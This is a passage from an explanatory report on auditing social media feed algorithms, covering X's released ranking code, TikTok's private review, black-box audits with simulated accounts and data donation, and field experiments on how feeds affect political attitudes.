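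Few people read such a release themselves. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, suggested that users give the code and their account data to a language model and ask what affects their reach, according to Social Media Today. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* points out that the most widely shared summary of the August code came from a Grok bot. Many people therefore learned about X's algorithm from an AI made by X's sister company.

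### Tracing the feed back to its sources

In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published the first systematic audit of a large platform's recommender code. They examined the September 2025 version, not the 2026 repository. Only one of the 176 algorithm audits in a 2025 review had inspected source code, and it studied news apps.

The code runs to 615,000 lines, too many to read usefully from start to finish, so the researchers worked backwards from the finished timeline. They first listed the components that X had described as live or recently changed. Then they followed the connections from the code that assembles the timeline to each of these components, and set aside any that the running product never called. For each remaining component, they traced every input back until they either found its source in the repository or reached something X hadn't released, which they call a dead-end. Finally,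 they sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What a reader can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | What the component does and with which values | The formula for an account's reputation score |
| II, parameter-dependent | What it does, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers strangers' posts, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III, interface only | That a decision happens and what comes out, but not how | Grok's labels |
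| IV, opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

The reputation formula shows what full inspectability means. X first computes a raw score with PageRank, a method that rates an account highly if highly rated accounts follow it. It then converts the raw score to a scale from 0 to 100:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw score), rounded and kept between 0 and 100

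An account with a raw score of 0.00001 gets 130 − 59.98, or about 70, before any penalty for following far more accounts than follow it back. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but not the PageRank run that produces the raw score, because its settings and data are missing.

To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer traced a reply from an author with a paid checkmark, scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that author. Settings outside the code determine which sources can retrieve the reply (class II), and some of those sources are external services (class III). The system then checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old, isn't a duplicate and is new to the viewer (class I). External services add the author's checkmark status, a measure of similarity between viewer and post and, if X has turned them on, Grok's labels (class III). An external ranking model called Navi then predicts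 15 viewer responses. The weights that combine these predictions into a score default to zero in the code, and X sets the real values elsewhere (class II). Unless X has changed them, two factors of 0.75, one for authors the viewer doesn't follow and one for replies, multiply the score by 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Up to four filters may then remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Otherwise, it joins about twenty other kinds of material, such as advertisements, in positions that anyone can read in the code (class I).

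The steps that can be read in the source code cover the reply's age, whether it is a repeat, and where the advertisements go. A reader can't reconstruct any step that evaluates the reply itself.

#### Mechanisms that may or may not matter

The audit also compared how successive versions of the code treat the paid checkmark. The explicit boosts of 2023 no longer run in the 2025 code, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input, which a search for boosts alone could miss. The effect of this input on reach could be zero or larger than that of the old multipliers, and reading the code can't show which.

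Grok can also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is for metrics only and doesn't affect recommendations. In the release, Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that uses the label, which supports the comment. However, the code can log how many left, right and neutral posts it served, together with the viewer's user ID. The logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X has turned it on or who reads the logs.

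#### Code that no longer runs

Checking which code actually runs kept Bekavac and Mayer from counting the settings of abandoned mechanisms among those X keeps secret. They found 36 references to parameters that the 2025 release doesn't define anywhere. Every one was defined in the July 2023 version, and the code that refers to them is left over from that version. The abandoned mechanisms included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, and a rule that let posts by verified authors reach strangers without the usual sign of interest from the viewer's network.

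### Which gaps X has closed

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in the code that does run. They didn't check these against the August 2026 release, and nobody has published an equally careful audit of that release. The last column below therefore relies on Antipov, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *What's missing*. "Unclear" means that their descriptions don't give a definite answer.

| Component in the 2025 code | What was missing | After August 2026 |
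|---|---|---|
| Navi ranking model | The model, its inputs and its parameters | Phoenix has taken its place |
| Phoenix, then an alternative to Navi | The model and definitions of the responses it predicts | Partly closed: design, training code and responses are public |
| SimClusters similarity scores | The services that supply them, and whether ranking uses them | Partly closed: more code is public |
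| Reputation score | Run settings and data | Open: the store of who follows whom is private |
| Source of Grok's labels | Prompts, model and the process that stores labels | Open: the prompts are private |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | The full set and the criteria, including for politics | Mostly open: many safety labels have public names |
| Grok's topic categories | Which topic each number stands for | Unclear |
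| Evergreen posts | Who or what selects them | Unclear |
| Evergreen videos | What fills the index | Unclear |
| Gold, gray and older checkmarks | How accounts get them | Unclear |
| Video carousel | All of the code behind it | Unclear |
| 30 ranking weights | The values in use | Closed |
| On/off switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | The values in use | Partly closed: many settings are public, but some vary between test groups |

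The release clearly closed only the gap in the ranking weights. That is a real gain, but the weights multiply predictions from a production model whose parameters and training data remain private. xAI's notes, as Onyx Digital Intelligence quotes them, describe this model as larger than the public one, with "more layers and wider embeddings", but give no figures.

The prompts that tell Grok how to label posts are not public. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on its code page, publishes a collection of Grok prompts, but these are for the chat assistant and the bot that answers users on X.

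Publishing the labelling prompts would help less than publishing the weights did. Bekavac and Mayer point out that a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. X's 2025 system labelled each post once and stored the result, so an auditor investigating why a post disappeared would need the stored label as well as the prompt and the model.

### Is this the code that runs?

Everything in the table assumes that X runs the code it publishes, and outsiders can't confirm that. Posts A and B from the earlier example scored 0.0577 and 0.0516. If X secretly multiplied the scores of all posts by B's author by 1.2, B would rise to 0.0619 and appear first. A viewer who knew the published formula would have no reason to suspect this, because B would also come first if the model had put the chance of a reply at 1.2% instead of 1%. Only someone who could see the predictions could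 tell the two cases apart.

Observing a feed can sometimes show that a platform isn't running its published code as written. If posts from a muted account keep appearing, for example, the public filter isn't working as written. But a feed that is consistent with the published code may also be consistent with many other programs. Published code also goes out of date. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. At one update every two days, X would have made nearly 400 updates between the July 2023 release and the next one in September 2025.

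A reviewer inside the company could do better by building the program from the published code, comparing its digital fingerprint with that of the program on X's servers, and rerunning a sample of recorded requests to see whether they produce the same feeds. The reviewer would also have to check the model and the settings, and repeat the whole check as the system changed. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, proposes a cryptographic alternative in which a company commits in advance to a fingerprint of its secret code and later proves, without revealing the code, that it produced a given decision. Such proofs would take an enormous amount of computation for a large model that scores thousands of posts per request.

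Musk has promised a review of the first kind. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 he said X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review and invite third parties to confirm that the published code was the code in use. The August release covered the For You feed and left out the labelling prompts. On 10 September, SpaceXAI's page listed nine public repositories, none of which held the rest of X's code. X kept changing the ranking weights in the public code into December, but there is no public sign that outside reviewers have examined the running system.

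X released Under the Hood, a pilot tool that gives some users a file summarizing the labels on their account and posts. Only accounts that have posted at least ten times in the past month qualify. A user who finds a label in the file can look up its effect in the code. For example, one label for breaches of civic-integrity rules can restrict a post to the author's own page, according to Antipov.

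The tool covers only labels, though. A post with no label may still reach nobody because the model predicts that few people will respond, and the file would look the same if X had secretly lowered the author's scores. The file gives totals, so it may not show which post was at fault. It also comes from X, so a user who doubts the published code has the same reason to doubt the file.

### TikTok's private review

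In the United States, TikTok has its code reviewed in private instead of publishing it. A 2024 law required its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the American service or see it banned. A joint venture took over in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9%, while the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took 15% each. According to the joint venture's announcement, it retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keeps the algorithm in Oracle's cloud. Oracle also helps review the source code continually and audits compliance with national security terms.

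This arrangement could let Oracle verify that the code it inspects is the code that runs, since it has both the code and the servers. Under an earlier plan, Project Texas, Oracle was to build the app from the code it had inspected, so that nobody could swap in a different version afterwards. The public has no such assurance, because it sees neither the code nor the findings, and Oracle owns part of the company it reviews.

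Retraining addresses the narrower worry that someone in China might have adjusted the model to promote or bury certain subjects. Training from scratch discards the old parameters and any tampering in them, but some of the tampering could survive if training starts from the old parameters. In either case, a bias in the code or in the choice of what to reward would carry over, and the new parameters would be just as hard to read as the old ones.

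Within days of the handover, users accused the new company of suppressing posts critical of the Trump administration, and the company blamed a power failure at a data center. Outsiders could not check either claim from the code review, which was designed to detect foreign interference, not to settle disputes between the company and its users.

### Seeing a system and understanding it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford foresaw much of this in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that the ideal of transparency wrongly assumes that seeing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to control. But a company can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find, a system can change faster than people can study it, and people who do understand a problem may have no power to make the company fix it. Because an algorithm works through its data, its engineers,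 its users and the institutions around it, Ananny and Crawford recommend studying all of these and not only the code.

X's releases illustrate the first link. The people who announced that one report cancels 468 likes had seen the weights without understanding them, and the 36 leftover parameters could have misled even specialists. But the argument doesn't show that publication is useless, and Ananny and Crawford don't claim that it is. A short note from X was enough to correct the mistake about reports.

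Publication can also do harm by helping people game the system, a risk the Knight First Amendment Institute raised in 2023. The risk from publishing ranking weights seems modest, since X withheld them on security grounds in January 2026 but published them seven months later. X has a better case for withholding the prompts for its spam labels, which it left out to reduce "gameability". A spammer with the prompt could run it on a similar language model and reword a message until it passed, without X noticing. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, no major platform publishes the prompts or parameters of the models it uses for moderation. Bluesky, a smaller network, has released the labelling tool its own moderators use, but that tool relies mostly on rules and user reports.

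Trade secrets are another reason for withholding material. A competitor could learn little from knowing that replies have a weight of 5, but could use Phoenix's trained parameters immediately. Neither concern rules out showing the material in confidence to auditors, since they would not use it to send spam or build a competing feed.

Bekavac and Mayer see partial code mainly as a guide to what auditors should request. If an auditor asks whether paying for a checkmark increases reach, X can answer in general terms. An auditor who has read the code can make specific requests, and an evasive answer to those would be easy to spot. For example, the auditor can ask X to score the same posts with the checkmark input on and off and hand over both sets of scores. For the political label, the auditor can ask whether the logging is on and which systems read the logs. For evergreen posts, the auditor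 can ask for the selection criteria and a sample of the posts selected.

Code can also help locate the source of a bias measured in the feed, by showing whether it could come from the sources of candidates, the ranking weights or a boost for paying users. If it comes from a boost, the platform can't blame its users' posts alone. But Bekavac and Mayer could ask such questions only because X had chosen to publish its code. Auditors of Instagram, YouTube or TikTok have no comparable release.

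## Testing a feed from outside

Researchers without access to a platform's code can still control what goes into its recommender system and record what comes out. This method, called a black-box audit, works on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok as well as on X. Interpreting the output is usually harder than recording it. If a third of the videos in someone's feed are about dieting, the recommender may be promoting them, the person may have searched for them, or a third of all videos posted that week may have been about dieting. Researchers need something to compare the feed with to tell these explanations apart, and the methods below differ mainly in how good that comparison is.

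### Simulated accounts

The simplest method is to create accounts, program them to behave in a chosen way, and record what the platform recommends to them. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) divides the work into training, validation and evaluation. The accounts first searched for and watched videos from partisan channels. The researchers then checked whether the accounts' main feeds reflected the intended political leaning. Finally, they compared the order in which TikTok showed each account the comments on the same videos. Without validation, a finding that left-wing and right-wing accounts saw comments in the same order might only mean that TikTok hadn't distinguished between the accounts.

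Small details of the set-up can affect the results. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan using accounts run on computers inside the country, with browsers set to Kyrgyz. The researchers used each account only once, so that videos watched in one test couldn't influence the next. They also recorded the homepage, search results, sidebar and autoplay videos, since a platform may choose each differently.

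Simulated accounts show how a recommender responds to a known pattern of behavior. Efstratiou and colleagues note that no real person's activity affects the result, so these audits can reveal what a platform recommends by default. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares each account's For You feed on X with its Following feed, which contains only posts by accounts it follows. The For You feed had a 39.2% higher share of toxic posts, a 32.3% higher share of polarizing posts, and a 14.2% higher share of political posts (about 43% of the feed, compared with 38%). It also showed left-leaning accounts over 22% more right-leaning content, but showed right-leaning accounts 17% less left-leaning content.

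*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that X also ranks the Following feed by algorithm, although that feed favors recent posts. It therefore isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, and the figures measure the difference between two ranked feeds.

The main weakness of simulated accounts is that they do what a programmer imagines a person would do. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of them on TikTok and reported that the app soon filled their feeds with whatever they lingered on. One account, programmed to linger on sad videos, was shown a great many depressing videos within half an hour. But AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) reports that Finnish researchers repeated the experiment later that year and didn't find this effect. A sad teenager probably also watches football and jokes, so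 an account that lingers only on sad videos may send TikTok a signal that no human would.

In newer audits, researchers try to make the accounts behave less mechanically. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), a language model predicts how a user with a given opinion would respond to each video, using information such as its description and transcript. This produces more varied behavior, but it is still a guess at how real users would behave. Even realistic accounts can't show how many real people have feeds like theirs.

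### Data donation

Data donation lets researchers see what real people see. Volunteers install a browser extension that records their feed, or they download their own records from the platform and pass them on. European data protection law has given people a right to such downloads since 2018.

The main error comes from who volunteers. Suppose a platform shows violent videos to 2% of its users, and those users are five times as likely as others to donate their data. They will make up 9.3% of the sample (0.02 × 5 ÷ (0.02 × 5 + 0.98)), and recruiting ten times as many people in the same way will not correct the figure. Browser extensions probably make this error worse than downloads do, because only people who are keen on auditing will install them, as one researcher told AlgorithmWatch. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but only the platform knows exactly who its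 users are.

A donated feed also has no built-in comparison. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, added one in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a test of YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. Their browser extension put a button on each video for rejecting it. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested" or "don't recommend channel" signal, removed the video from the volunteer's watch history, or, in the control group, sent nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

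| What the button did | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removed the video from the watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla assigned the groups at random, so the volunteers' unusual enthusiasm can't explain the differences between the buttons, though the percentages might differ for other users. It is harder to decide which recommendations count as unwanted. Mozilla counted videos that resembled the rejected one. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, so a person who rejects one video about a war may still get others.

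*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) uses simulated accounts in TikTok's mobile app to examine the "Not Interested" control. Most earlier audits avoided the app because browsers are easier to automate. The paper also points out that a control's effect may be detectable in an audit but much smaller than users expect.

### Separating the recommender from the user

To find out how much a recommender contributes to partisan viewing, researchers need to compare its suggestions with the user's own viewing. Suppose an account trained on a person's YouTube history always accepts the site's suggestions and ends up watching videos with an average partisan score of 0.10, where 0 is neutral. Researchers running an ordinary audit would report that YouTube recommends partisan videos. But if that person went on to watch videos averaging 0.15, the suggestions were less partisan than the person's own viewing.

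Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, obtained both. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing a market research company records. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are too rare to appear in useful numbers otherwise. The procedure for each history was as follows:

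1. Four simulated accounts watch the same 60 videos from the person's history, so that YouTube has the same information about all of them.
2. One account continues with the next 60 videos that the person actually watched.
3. The other three ignore the person and follow a rule. One always takes the first video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
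4. The researchers subtract the average partisan score of each rule-following account from that of the account that copied the person.

They repeated this up to three times per history, which gave 1,304 runs of 120 videos. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the accounts that copied people. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. After allowing for viewing history, the basic difference was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the first sidebar video and 0.016 for a random sidebar video. One standard deviation of the partisan score is 0.08, so even the largest effect is moderate.

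A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's interests change. Accounts copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still appearing on the homepage after 90. When accounts had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, only the homepage took longer to adjust.

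This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender was pulling the average viewer toward extremes in early 2023. However, Hosseinmardi and colleagues treated a person's viewing history as a record of their preferences, and YouTube had probably recommended some of those videos. If recommendations gave someone a taste for far-right channels in 2021, they would have counted that taste as the person's own. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and tested only desktop browsing. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to show less borderline content, and nobody can rerun the experiment on the earlier version.

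In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues separated the two influences by asking people what they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed an extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalized feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and reported what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

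The chronological tweets show what people get from the accounts they chose to follow, and the ratings show which individual tweets they would choose. The results below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Personalized feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
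| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| How much readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
| How much readers wanted such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the personalized feed. But readers wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed, and a platform that measured only engagement would not detect this.

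Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make their feeds more one-sided. But there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and few of them may have been civil tweets from the other side.

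The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. The comparison also probably underestimates the algorithm's total effect, because people often follow accounts that the personalized feed has shown them, and those accounts' posts then appear in the chronological feed too.

### Experiments on real users

None of these methods shows whether a feed changes what people think outside the app. To find out, researchers need randomized experiments like the platforms' own A/B tests. Outsiders can't change a platform's servers, but they have found two ways to change the feed a person sees.

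One way to test a feed from outside is to rearrange it in a user's browser. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave X users an extension that intercepted the For You feed, sent it to a server for reordering and displayed the result. This caused a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened. On the server, a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The researchers classed a post as polarizing if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds did.

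The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without changes, one group spent a week with polarizing posts moved far down the feed, and another spent a week with extra polarizing posts added. Each had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

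| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth toward the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Change in anger while using X (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The researchers compare the two-degree change to about three years of cooling in feelings between American parties. That is a lot for one week, but both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. Oddly, a 23% increase in exposure had as large an effect as a 91% reduction. The changes in anger had faded by the final survey, and nobody knows how long the changes in warmth lasted. Even so, two separate experiments found effects in opposite directions, as predicted, and about three-quarters of participants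 reported noticing no change in their experience of X, so participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The extension could move posts down or insert ones from other participants' feeds, but it couldn't change how X chose posts. The experiment therefore shows how a different ranking would affect people, not how X's own ranking affects them.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's ranking with a setting that every user already had. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The study could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on separately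 from those of switching it off.

| Change, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
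| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on current issues to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. The group that switched it off was three times as large as the group that switched it on, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. The researchers think the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they left it. Feeds collected from several hundred participants support this explanation. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones, 27% more from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations.

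However, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, and they may react to new content differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues got the same result after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Without X's help, they also had to trust participants to use the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The analysis keeps the other 15% in their assigned groups, so it probably understates the effect somewhat.

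Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the opposing one. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized experiments are poorly suited to studying society-wide polarization anyway, because people in the two groups affect each other, as they do in a platform's A/B tests.

### When the platform changes the feed during a study

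Researchers can run much more ambitious experiments with a platform's help, but they then depend on it to keep the feed stable or disclose any changes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and level of polarization did not change significantly. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users and also had no detectable effect on their opinions. Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, quotes Guess as finding only "limited evidence"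 that feed ranking and viral sharing affected political attitudes.

Meta had altered Facebook's usual feed around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that it had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, many of them meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper by Guess and colleagues doesn't mention these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

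The emergency changes could explain part of one of the experiment's main results, that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In a rough calculation where the chronological feed's share is 100, the algorithmic feed's was 59.1. Undoing a 24% reduction raises this to 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, so the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content. But election day came about six weeks into the thirteen-week experiment. If the reduction applied only to the remaining seven weeks, the corrected difference is about 32%.

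On these figures, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The two studies also define "untrustworthy" differently. One counts any post by users with at least two reports against them, and the other uses an outside organization's ratings of news sites.

The timing is hard to correct for because most of the changes remain secret. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Under one, Facebook demoted posts in proportion to its confidence that they were hate speech or incitement, so a post with a 60% chance of breaking the rules lost 60% of its distribution. On 30 November 2020, Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud, and in early December, while the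 experiment was still running, it ended the proportional demotions too. The control group therefore saw several versions of the feed during the experiment.

Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study. Meta and its research partners also said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposts part of a Wall Street Journal report. The authors stand by their results. The journal *Science* decided that the paper needed no correction, but published an editorial to tell readers about the concerns.

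Even without the emergency changes, the result wouldn't rule out a political effect of Facebook's algorithm, because the experiment measured what happened when people stopped using the algorithmic feed. On X, stopping also had no effect on attitudes, but starting did. Nobody has run the equivalent of the "switched on" experiment on Facebook.

Researchers who work independently of a platform can still miss hidden changes to its feed. X could have altered its algorithm during the 2023 experiment without Gauthier and colleagues finding out. Researchers now often register their plans in advance so that they can't adjust their analysis to suit the results, but platforms have no similar duty to record changes to the feed. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could even improve its feed temporarily to look better if it knew it was being studied.

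### Why audits of the same platform disagree

Two careful audits of the same platform can reach opposite conclusions, and both be right, if they stop at different times or check different parts of the site. In the YouTube experiment on changing interests, the sidebar still showed far-right content 10 videos after an account lost interest in it, but no longer did after 50. The homepage still showed some far-right videos at that point.

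How the accounts are set up also matters. In trial runs, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that being logged in or out changed how closely YouTube's suggestions matched an account's history. They cleared the watch history and reused their accounts, whereas the researchers in Kyrgyzstan used each account only once. If clearing the history leaves some trace, reusing an account would carry it into the next test, though Hosseinmardi and colleagues saw no sign of this in their early measurements.

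The same test can give different results at different times, because both the recommender and the available posts change. Huszár and colleagues found no significant difference between Germany's main left and right parties on Twitter in 2020. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* found that by early 2025, X's default feed was showing more content from the far-right AfD than from any other German party. In between, the company had changed owners and rebuilt much of its ranking. But the studies also made different comparisons, since the earlier one compared the left with the main party of the right, which wasn't the AfD. The 2025 study attributes the AfD's lead partly to the engagement its posts attract and partly to unknown factors related to party.

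Audits also differ in what they count. If Piccardi and colleagues had required only two of the eight attitudes instead of four, they would have found more polarizing posts in the same feeds. The baseline matters just as much. Suppose 6% of the posts in a personalized feed are toxic, compared with 4% in the person's chronological feed and 8% of all posts on the platform. An audit that compared the personalized feed with the chronological one could correctly report that the algorithm raises exposure to toxic posts by half, while an audit that compared it with all posts could correctly report that the algorithm lowers exposure by a quarter.

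For these reasons, a single audit is best read as a result about one kind of account, in one period, against one baseline. A finding deserves more confidence when different methods produce it. The personalized feed gave right-leaning content more exposure in Twitter's internal experiment in 2020, in the feeds collected from X users in 2023 and in the AI-agent audit of 2026. These studies used different samples and measures, and the company had a different owner in 2020, so a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the pattern. None of the three establishes its cause.

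### Detection, blocking and terms of service

Platforms constantly look for automated accounts, mainly to stop spam and fraud, and their systems may not distinguish a researcher's test account from a spammer's. If the platform blocks the account, the researcher at least knows about it. It is worse if the platform quietly treats the account differently, because the audit then measures a feed that no ordinary user gets.

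Researchers therefore try to make their test accounts look like those of ordinary users. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* routed its accounts through 100 American home internet addresses, matched each account's language and time zone to its address, and tested the set-up against several bot detectors. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had their accounts watch each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes, and pause between videos. Passing a public bot detector doesn't prove that TikTok or YouTube was fooled, since the platforms have far more data and don't publish their methods. A better check is to compare the simulated feeds with feeds donated by real users who have similar habits.

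Terms of service add a legal risk, because they commonly prohibit fake accounts and automated data collection, which covers most of what these audits do. Volunteers' consent doesn't necessarily protect researchers. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. A company can use its own rules to stop an audit it dislikes, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason it gives is the real one.

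Platforms can also end a line of research by closing a data service. Efstratiou and colleagues note that many audits of YouTube relied on functions of its programming interface that no longer exist. Milli and colleagues used Twitter's interface to collect chronological feeds in February 2023, around the time the company announced that it would end free access. Meta stopped updating the data that Bagchi and colleagues used in 2022. In the European Union, researchers now have some legal rights to platform data, but these rights don't restore the old tools.

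*Why am I seeing this?* (Guidotti, Patania and colleagues, 2025) proposes using public user behavior, rather than test accounts, to infer which recommender a platform uses. The method trains a model of user behavior under each of several possible recommenders and checks which model best predicts what people did. In simulations based on networks of academic co-authors, the model for the correct recommender usually predicted best. A real platform's recommender wouldn't be among the candidates, though, so the method could at most identify which known type it resembles.

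### How much can outside tests establish?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing a system only through its inputs and outputs can't support a thorough audit. Auditors who test this way find only the failures that their inputs trigger. They can't examine parts of the system separately, their explanations of its behavior are unreliable, and they learn little about how to fix a problem. The paper calls for access to the model's parameters and internal calculations, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Most of its evidence concerns language models.

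Much of the argument applies even more strongly to feeds. An auditor can send a language model the same question a thousand times, but AlgorithmWatch points out that nobody can run exactly the same test of a feed twice. Rare failures are easy to miss. If one feed in 10,000 contains something seriously harmful, an audit of 100 randomly chosen feeds has about a 1% chance of including one. Li and Gao observe that neither audits nor field experiments can change a single component inside the algorithm, so they had to rebuild X's ranking in a simulation.

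Feed auditors most need logs, experiment results and a dated list of changes, which is somewhat different from the access Casper and colleagues emphasize. With these records, auditors could have answered most of the questions raised above, including what Facebook's control group actually saw in 2020. A recommender's parameters are less useful because even its own engineers can learn little from them. Jonathan Stray, a researcher who studies recommender systems, told AlgorithmWatch that audits in cooperation with the platform would be the most reliable kind, but that even with full access "it's not yet clear exactly how an audit would work".

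Tests from outside have still established a good deal without needing any platform to open its systems. They have shown that Twitter's personalized feed promoted political posts that its users wanted less, that most of YouTube's buttons for rejecting videos had little effect, and that TikTok gave people false reasons for its recommendations. The experiments on X users also showed that the order of a feed can change political attitudes.

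In each of these successes, one clear counterexample or measurable difference was enough. An outside test can refute a platform's claim about its system with a few hundred observations, but, like an engineer's own tests, it can't prove that the system is safe. Outside and inside access can therefore support each other. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) suggests using outside audits as an independent check on the official reports that European law requires.

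In 2020, one user showed how this can work by testing Twitter's picture cropping rather than its feed. The user posted an image containing both Barack Obama, who is Black, and the white senator Mitch McConnell, and Twitter's software cropped out Obama. One image proves very little, since the software might have reacted to a tie or the lighting. But the post spread widely, Twitter stopped using the software, and later analysis confirmed that the software had favored certain skin tones.

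## Risk assessments and audits required by law

The Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit by an outside auditor, who has a right to internal data that researchers testing a feed from outside lack. The auditor checks a series of linked duties, starting with what the platform must tell its users.

### From the terms of service to the audit

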